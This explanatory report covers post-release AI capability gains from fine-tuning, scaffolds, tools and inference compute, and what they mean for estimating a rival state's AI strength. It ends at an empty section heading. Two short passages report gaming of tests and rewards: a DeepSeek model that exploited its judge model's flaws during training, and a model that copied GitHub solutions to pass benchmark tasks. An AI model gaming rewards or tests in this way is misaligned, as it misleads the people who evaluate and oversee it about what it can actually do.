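# How AI Models Gain Capability After Release, and What That Does to Estimates of a Rival's Strength

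## What can change after an AI model is released

Post-release capability growth is any rise in what an AI model can do after its release. The developer may keep training the model, or someone else may build better software around it, connect it to new tools, or let it work longer on each problem. These gains matter to the engineers who test models for danger, because a model that seemed harmless at release may later become dangerous. They also matter to governments, which judge a rival country's AI strength partly by its released models' test scores.

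### How developers make and release a model

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished list of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has the list and enough computer chips can run it.

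*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes model development in stages. The most expensive is pre-training, in which the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but few polished skills. Post-training then adapts the base model. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples or rewards. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on a large set of radiological images. Reinforcement learning is the form of fine-tuning that rewards successful attempts, and it suits mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answer.

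Developers often keep fine-tuning a model that is already in use, so it gains abilities over successive rounds without a new pre-training run. Bengio and colleagues also observe that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Both can happen as easily after release as before.

Developers release models as either open-weight or closed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. The developer can monitor its use, alter it or withdraw it, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them.

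### Four routes to later gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the term post-training enhancement for any technique that improves a model's performance after pre-training. They compare these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is what a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have, and most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5. The measure overstates the value of narrow enhancements, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, because they help only with certain tasks, while more training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

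**Fine-tuning** changes the weights. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and trained it further, first on a large body of mostly computer code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, a test the company built from its own engineers' work. That test favors the new model, because Cursor trained it in the same software that it used for the test. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On a public test of bug-fixing in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for the original model, and by that figure the gain would be only 0.7 points.

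A **scaffold** is the software around a model that prompts it, runs its tools, manages its memory and lets it act in many steps. Developers can change it without changing the model's weights. A Princeton group runs CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025 the group reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the group's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The Claude Code run also cost little more than half as much, according to the group's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. With the same switch, the older Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The group was unsure why, but suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to suit Claude Code.

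**Tools** are outside programs that a model can use, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser. A model with a browser can look up the answer to a factual question and cite the page, instead of relying on what it learned in training. Adding tools overlaps with fine-tuning, because a model often needs a little fine-tuning before it uses a new tool well.

**Inference compute** is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Engineers usually count it in tokens, the small units of text a model reads or writes, and the token budget is the most it may use on one attempt. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of using more tokens with a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? One system answered immediately with a sugar cube. Another wrote out its reasoning first, considered a pencil, coffee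 beans and a candle, and settled on coffee beans. The two systems were also trained differently, so the extra tokens don't explain all of the improvement. Another way to use more compute is to have the model produce a hundred solutions and a second program pick the best.

In December 2024, OpenAI shared early results from its model o3 that showed many researchers how much inference compute, the computing power a model uses to work on a problem, can matter. Bengio (2025) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, Bengio included, had thought out of reach, and suggested that more computing power per problem might help overcome earlier limits. Because a score depends on how much inference compute the model uses, a capability curve, which plots performance against inference compute, is more informative than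 a single score.

### Who can use each route

The developer can use all four, and in principle so can its government, by contract or by law. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the US Department of Defense signed agreements in May 2026 with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The department has also planned for companies to train copies of their models on military secrets inside accredited data centres, as described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. These would be separate versions made specifically for military use, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. A foreign analyst could learn nothing certain about the military version by testing the public one.

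Anyone who holds a model's weights can also use all four routes, wherever they live, which is how an American company came to improve a Chinese model. Money is less of a barrier than it is for pre-training. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same work, concludes that regulators can no longer watch only the few organisations with vast computing resources. Some training runs after release are still large, such as Cursor's, which used chips in three regions. A rival can also obtain a closed model's weights through theft.

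An ordinary customer of a closed model can build a scaffold, attach tools and pay for more tokens, but cannot change the weights unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

Most estimates of a model's ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A completed task shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may reflect either a real limit or poor elicitation. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this point a commonplace.

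Some of the failures recorded on CORE-Bench came from faults in the test. After the change of scaffold, the Princeton group checked the remaining failures by hand. The automatic grader had marked eight sound answers wrong, and one task was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. Correcting for these faults raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed them earlier because the best systems were scoring around 20% when the group built the test. Government testers face similar measurement problems. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that CAISI's scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budget.

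A benchmark score is not always a safe lower bound on ability either. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, list ways benchmarks overstate ability, including test questions leaking into training data and developers training for anything a benchmark specifies precisely. A correct answer to a leaked question shows only that the model can answer that question. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that a score supports an inference about ability but never measures it directly. A single success also doesn't establish reliability. When Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, which shows that the task is possible but not how often the agent would succeed.

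A model that scores low on a test may already have the ability without the testers finding it, or it may lack the ability and gain it later through further training. Testers can reduce the chance of missing an ability by working harder, but on release day they cannot measure the effects of training that has not happened yet. A rival's model is harder still to assess because its strength depends on how much the rival's own engineers can get out of it, and Barnett and Thiergart note that the skill of a well-funded state is secret. Tests therefore give an analyst a minimum for what the model can do, but no reliable maximum.

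### The security dilemma, and what a state can count

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account of why uncertainty about a rival is dangerous. No authority stands above states to enforce agreements, so even a state that wants only to keep what it has must provide for its own defence. The security dilemma is that many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe, and those states respond in kind.

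Jervis's main illustration is naval. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that strong would inevitably threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany began building its own powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were half right but overlooked that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British navy. Statesmen who do not understand the dilemma take the other side's reaction as proof of aggression, and believe that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by arming. But Jervis does not recommend trusting everyone. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the existing order, with disastrous results.

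In this account, a margin of safety and inspection both ease the dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, while inspection calms immediate worries and gives warning of future ones. But inspectors need something they can observe, such as shipyards and warships, which are hard to hide. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, cites the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and are visible to technical means of observation. Warheads were harder to inspect, and the Soviet Union had weapons it could upgrade after the Americans had counted them, but these were still physical objects that could be counted.

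*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and expects different governments to reach different conclusions about how it shifts the balance of power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. The same brief considers monitoring computing hardware more promising. Chips are physical, and counting them helps estimate how many models a state can train and run, though it reveals much less about how good any one of them is.

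### The argument for assuming the worst

Governments and analysts often express a rival's position as a lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model of equal measured ability. Saying only that a rival is eight months behind gives a static estimate, a value for one date that the user then assumes will continue to hold. The argument against relying on static estimates has four steps.

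1. A model's ability rises after release.
2. An estimate made at release therefore understates what the model will be able to do.
3. Nobody can say by how much.
4. A prudent state should therefore assume the worst, and treat any rival model as having an unknown upper bound.

A model's potential to improve after release does not necessarily make an earlier estimate of a rival's lag wrong. Improving a released model takes work, which does not always succeed, as Cursor's bug-fixing scores and Opus 4.1's lower performance in a new scaffold both suggest. Even if the model does improve, the original estimate of its ability may not have been too low, because leaked test questions could have inflated it by more than the later gains add. And because a lag compares two models, it may still be roughly right if the leader's model improves about as much as the rival's, even though both scores are out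 of date.

The most contested claim is that nobody can say how much capability a model will gain after release. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means acting before a model reaches a dangerous level to leave room for later improvements. Choosing the buffer's size requires some idea of how large those improvements will be, and past gains might provide one. Barnett and Thiergart would answer that past gains are no guarantee of future ones, since a new way of eliciting a model's capabilities can bring a sudden jump.

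Assuming the worst could be a mistake even if the other three steps were sound. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Russians built the bomb first. They disagreed more about how dangerous it would be to fall behind than about Soviet progress. A state that assumes the worst about a rival's AI sides with the advocates on that question, and it must also decide how much preparation would ever be enough against a model whose capabilities have no known limit.

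## Adding tools and scaffolds to an unchanged model

Even an ordinary customer of a closed model can add tools and scaffolds to it, and an outside analyst may never see this work. The usual size of the resulting gains therefore matters a good deal for judging how far a rival's model could exceed its published scores.

### One scale for many techniques

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first attempt to put such gains on a single scale. They took results from papers that had each introduced a technique, and ran no new experiments. They sorted the techniques into five types: tools, prompting (changing the text the model receives), scaffolding, solution choice (producing several answers and picking one), and data (better examples for fine-tuning).

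Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz, so comparing raw scores would mean little. The compute-equivalent gain avoids this problem, and calculating it takes four steps:

1. Train a model efficiently with an amount of compute C, and measure its score p without the enhancement. "Efficiently" means that no smaller training run could have reached p.
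2. Measure the score p* of a model that had the same training compute C and also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is the hardest because researchers seldom train enough plain models of different sizes to find one that exactly matches the enhanced model. Davidson and colleagues usually estimated a minimum gain instead. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

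Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Training Toolformer's underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. So on those tests, the tools helped the small model at least as much as 20 times more training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, around 0.1% of the number used to train the underlying model.

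The same model gained less on other tests. In question answering, it beat a model with about seven times its training compute, so its gain there was above 7. In translation, it showed no significant improvement, even though it could use a translator. The gain from a single enhancement can therefore range from 1 (no improvement) to more than 20, depending on the test.

One example of each type shows how much the costs varied as well:

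| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
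| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Many of the surveyed gains were above 20. One-time costs were usually small, but running costs ranged from no increase to 100 times or more. A hundredfold increase would be too expensive for a service with millions of users, but someone who needs answers to a few hard questions can easily afford it.

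Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, partly because researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. The gain can also look large because extra training compute barely improves scores on a given test. The figure for chain of thought came from a family of Google models whose largest member had too little training data for its size, which made it a weak comparison. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated with better-trained models and less mathematical tests, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05, because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. When the model trained on cleaned scientific papers also took a majority vote over many answers, fitting a simple curve to its scores gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues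 called some of these estimates implausibly high.

Davidson and colleagues also could not say how large the combined gain from several techniques would be. If gains simply multiplied, five techniques that each matched a fivefold increase in training compute would together match an increase of more than 3,000-fold. They suspected diminishing returns, but few papers had measured techniques both separately and together.

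Scaffolds fit the scale worst. Many of them let a model do something that a bare model cannot do at any size, such as running chemistry experiments through laboratory equipment, so C′ does not exist for them. Davidson and colleagues thought comparing one scaffold with another was more promising, although there was little data for this at the time.

Their survey is now dated. Its strongest model was GPT-4, and many of its examples used GPT-3 or models of similar age. Many researchers have since made the comparison it lacked, holding a model fixed and changing the scaffold. They generally report the difference in percentage points and cost, so the newer results don't convert neatly into compute-equivalent gains.

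### Same model, different scaffold

METR, an American research group that measures what AI agents can do, ran an early experiment with versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks (METR, 2024). With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added tools for editing files and browsing the web, improved the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight proposed actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the success rate only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work.

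METR (2026) found no significant difference between its own general scaffolds and AI companies' coding products when measuring a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. By 2026 some readers doubted METR's newer measurements because they expected Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had put much effort into, to do better than general scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code against ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it compared Codex against Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token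 budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

This seems to conflict with CORE-Bench, where moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code nearly doubled its score. The tasks differed, but the discrepancy is probably mostly due to the scaffolds Claude Code was compared with. On the Princeton group's standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 had scored below the older Opus 4.1, which suggests that the scaffold was holding the newer model back. METR's plain loop probably left much less room for improvement.

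Results from experiments on programming tasks are mostly consistent with METR's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 software tasks under three scaffolds. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.3's score by at most 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by at most 1.7. Only the weakest model, Inkling, varied widely, from 84.1% to 91.6%. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

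These differences are small partly because the two stronger models already solved about 96% of the tasks, leaving little room to improve. Percentage points also understate improvement near the top of a scale. Kimi K3's rise from 96.0% to 97.7%, for example, removed about two-fifths of its failures.

Token use varied much more between scaffolds than success rates did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points across the scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Differences in how the programs count tokens may explain some of that gap, but it is too large for them to explain all of it. *BankerToolBench* (2026)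 likewise reports that, in investment banking tasks, the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a substantial one on running time.

Tools can inflate a score without making the model better at the task. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with internet access had copied solutions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. An analyst who credited the other 114 to the model's programming ability would have overestimated that ability.

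Other experiments found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose one. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), one model solved 24% of a set of command-line tasks with a basic starting scaffold, and between 33% and 61% with five ready-made ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 53% and 73% on simulated customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold, but with 15 tasks per scaffold, that is a difference of only three tasks.

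*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful of the experiments that found a large effect. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published predictions before testing five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a plain ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

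That 28-point gap should be discounted somewhat. It excludes runs broken by a faulty connection to Anthropic's service, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have restored some of the lost benefit.

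Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Dan and colleagues about how much scaffolds matter. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for models in different scaffolds. After allowing for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. In the strongest cases, moving from a general scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of the same accuracy about 100-fold. Prices for a given level of performance typically fall about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

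The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Dan and colleagues compared three competent coding scaffolds on coding tasks. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one particular general scaffold, and they warn that their results depend on that baseline. Some specialised scaffolds may also be fitted too closely to their own benchmark to work as well elsewhere. So a large scaffold effect often means that the starting scaffold was poor or unsuited to the task.

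### Scaffolds that programs improve automatically

Engineers used to write all scaffolds by hand. In 2026 several groups had models write them, which is cheaper and easier to repeat for each new model.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and let it revise its own scaffold in a loop. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The model then proposes several small changes to the scaffold, each aimed at one cause. The system tests every change and keeps those that raise the score on at least one of two sets of tasks without lowering it on the other. The useful changes were often mundane, such as creating the required output files earlier for MiniMax M2.5 and not repeating a failed command for Qwen3.5.

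On Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose records the model never saw, MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5's from 23.8% to 38.1% and GLM-5's from 42.9% to 57.1%. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little. The system used scores on those same tasks to decide which changes to keep, so the tasks are not a fully independent test. The starting scaffold was also deliberately minimal, which left much to improve.

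A scaffold made for one model can also help others. *StarHarness* (2026) describes one that its developers evolved with GPT-5.4 and then moved, unchanged, to other models. On ITBench, a test of IT operations work, the results were:

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6% | 70.0% | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 79.4% | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 75.0% | 35.0 |
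| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% | 27.9 |

In the original scaffold, the strongest model scored 25 points higher than the weakest. In the evolved one, all four models were within 10 points of each other, and the small GPT-5.4-mini finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. An analyst who relied on the original scaffold would have greatly overestimated the spread between these models on this kind of work.

Automatic search does not always find a better scaffold. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports ten rounds of search for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 89 command-line tasks. The model solved 70.8% of the tasks with the starting scaffold. The best of the ten new scaffolds also reached 70.8%, and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. The paper attributes this to the model's strength, because stronger models need less scaffolding. Ten candidates from one search are weak evidence for that, especially as the starting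 scaffold was already good.

Tuning a scaffold in advance can even make agents perform worse. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents had four hours to make software run faster. They achieved a 1.44-fold speed-up with a fixed scaffold, but only 1.28-fold with one that the researchers had optimised beforehand on other tasks. Agents that could rewrite their scaffold during the task reached 1.70-fold, at a lower cost than with the fixed scaffold. They were still improving in the last two hours, when progress with the fixed scaffold had nearly stopped.

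### Whether newer models absorb what scaffolds supplied

Some techniques that began as scaffolds are now trained into the model. In the 2023 survey, chain of thought was a way of writing prompts. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length unprompted. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how even a base model can learn this by practicing on mathematics problems, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. More broadly, according to the newsletter, post-training mostly draws out abilities already latent in the base model. If so, a scaffold and further training may often draw out the same ability, and a model that has had one will gain less from the other.

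*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores from several scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. More complex scaffolds were not reliably better. The narrower range for the later models is a little hard to interpret, because it combines two models and higher scores leave less room for variation.

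Results on GAIA are more mixed. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the same questions. One reading is that models learn to do for themselves what a scaffold supplies on tasks they have largely mastered, but still need help on tasks at the edge of their ability.

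Developers can also train a model and its scaffold together. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a method that searches for scaffold changes and also updates the model. Each update changes the failures that the next search has to address, so absorption doesn't end the need for scaffolds here. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic may benefit from training Claude inside Claude Code, though their data cannot show it. They consider that future models might build whatever tools they need, but expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so.

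### How large the hidden gain might be

An analyst judging a rival's model will miss any capability that the rival's best possible scaffold would add beyond the analyst's own. On programming tasks this gap currently seems modest. Several good scaffolds are free to download, and in the experiments that compared them, the success rate usually changed by less than 8 percentage points. But the rival might run the model far more cheaply than the analyst assumed and spend the savings on more attempts or larger token budgets.

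The gap could be much larger on less familiar work. Few people outside a government will have built scaffolds for planning a military operation or analysing intercepted messages, so an outside tester would probably start with a general scaffold, the kind that lost by 30 points or more. METR raised a similar concern in 2024, noting that dangerous abilities may be further from the tasks developers have already optimised for, which would leave more easy improvements to find.

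An analyst can shrink the gap by testing a model in several scaffolds and taking the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend for estimating maximum ability. This works best for open-weight models, which the analyst can run with any software. The analyst doesn't need the rival's own scaffold, since the one evolved with GPT-5.4 also helped Qwen models. Closed scaffolds also sometimes leak, as Claude Code's did by accident in March 2026.

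Comparing two models is harder, because a new scaffold rarely helps both equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on a web browsing test, though the lower figure is very uncertain. On ITBench, the better scaffold helped the weaker models most, which would shorten the lag of a rival with a weaker model. On the harder GAIA questions, the better scaffold helped Anthropic's models more than GPT-5.5. On some benchmarks, switching scaffolds improved one model's results and worsened another's. An analyst who measures a lag in only one scaffold may therefore overestimate or underestimate it, depending on the models and the work.

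## Further training of one base model: DeepSeek V3 and its successors

Unlike tools and scaffolds, further training changes a model's weights. Outsiders can seldom trace its effects, because most developers publish little about how one release grew out of the last. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published more than most. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model, with a report on its training and the cost. It released five main successors over the next twelve months. Readers can use DeepSeek's reports to tell, at least roughly, which gains came from the original pre-training run and which needed new work.

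### Which releases share a base

V3's base model has 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of which are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1, a long-reasoning model released in January 2025, started from the same base weights, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*.

The evidence for the two spring updates is less direct. DeepSeek's (2025) March announcement of V3-0324, a new version of V3, advertised better reasoning but did not name the base. The May version of R1, R1-0528, kept the original architecture, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek credited its gains to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*. The strongest evidence that no new base appeared that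 spring is that DeepSeek went back to the original V3 base to make V3.1 in August, according to its model card. It would hardly have done so if it had owned a better one.

For V3.1, DeepSeek did some new pre-training. It trained the old base on another 839 billion tokens so that the model could handle longer inputs. V3.2, released in December 2025, also changed the architecture. An ordinary model compares each token with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a small added component that picks out the 2,048 earlier tokens most worth comparing. DeepSeek trained this component on 2 billion tokens with all the other weights frozen, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion.

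| Release | Starting weights | Extra pre-training | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | V3 base | None | Original |
| R1, January 2025 | V3 base | None | Unchanged |
| V3-0324, March 2025 | Very probably V3 base | None announced | Unchanged |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | V3 base, or a model made from it | None announced | Unchanged |
| V3.1, August 2025 | V3 base | 839 billion tokens | Unchanged |
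| V3.2, December 2025 | Base of the last V3.1 version | 946 billion tokens | Sparse attention |

The extra pre-training totals about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% of the original run. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists six DeepSeek models that shared the V3 architecture by May 2025, including a side branch trained specifically to write formal mathematical proofs.

### How reinforcement learning raised the scores

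R1 is the cleanest case, because the base did not change at all. Guo and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base and called the result R1-Zero. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers collect questions whose answers a program can check. The set for R1 included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and a similar number of programming tasks.
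2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning.
3. A program gives each answer a reward, r, of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. It does not grade the reasoning. (A separate reward covers the layout of the answer.)
4. The program compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It also limits how far a single update can move the model.

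Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already gets right some of the time, so when DeepSeek's engineers wrote practice tasks for V3.2, they kept only those that the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

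R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had written training examples of this behaviour. But V3's training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models have substantial unused potential for reasoning.

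Measuring from 15.6% slightly overstates the method's gain, because that is the raw base model's score. V3 as released scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%, a gain of about 41 points between released models. Leaked questions could account for some of that gain, because the base model's training data runs to July 2024, after the 2024 contest. DeepSeek removed text that matched test questions but acknowledges that paraphrases may remain. R1 also scored 70% on the 2025 contest, which took place after its release, so leaks cannot explain much of the gain.

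R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. Guo and colleagues therefore made R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, and reinforcement learning again. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and slightly better on AIME. However, R1-Zero scored higher on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%). Anyone who tested only R1 would have underestimated how well the same base model could do on those two tests with training that DeepSeek had already carried out.

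The method depends on a reliable way to check answers. For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek used a second model to judge them. When training against that judge went on too long, the rewards kept rising while the model's programming ability fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's flaws. DeepSeek therefore used the judge's rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage.

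### What it cost

DeepSeek puts R1's training at 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. V3's training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million. Turning the V3 base into R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3, and the two main reinforcement learning runs would take no more than 12 days on 512 chips. Both totals cover only the final runs and leave out earlier experiments, which for R1 included trials on a smaller model. R1 also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. A company that had to work out the method itself would have spent much more, but DeepSeek published it.

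Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total and a low share even then. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

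### A year of scores

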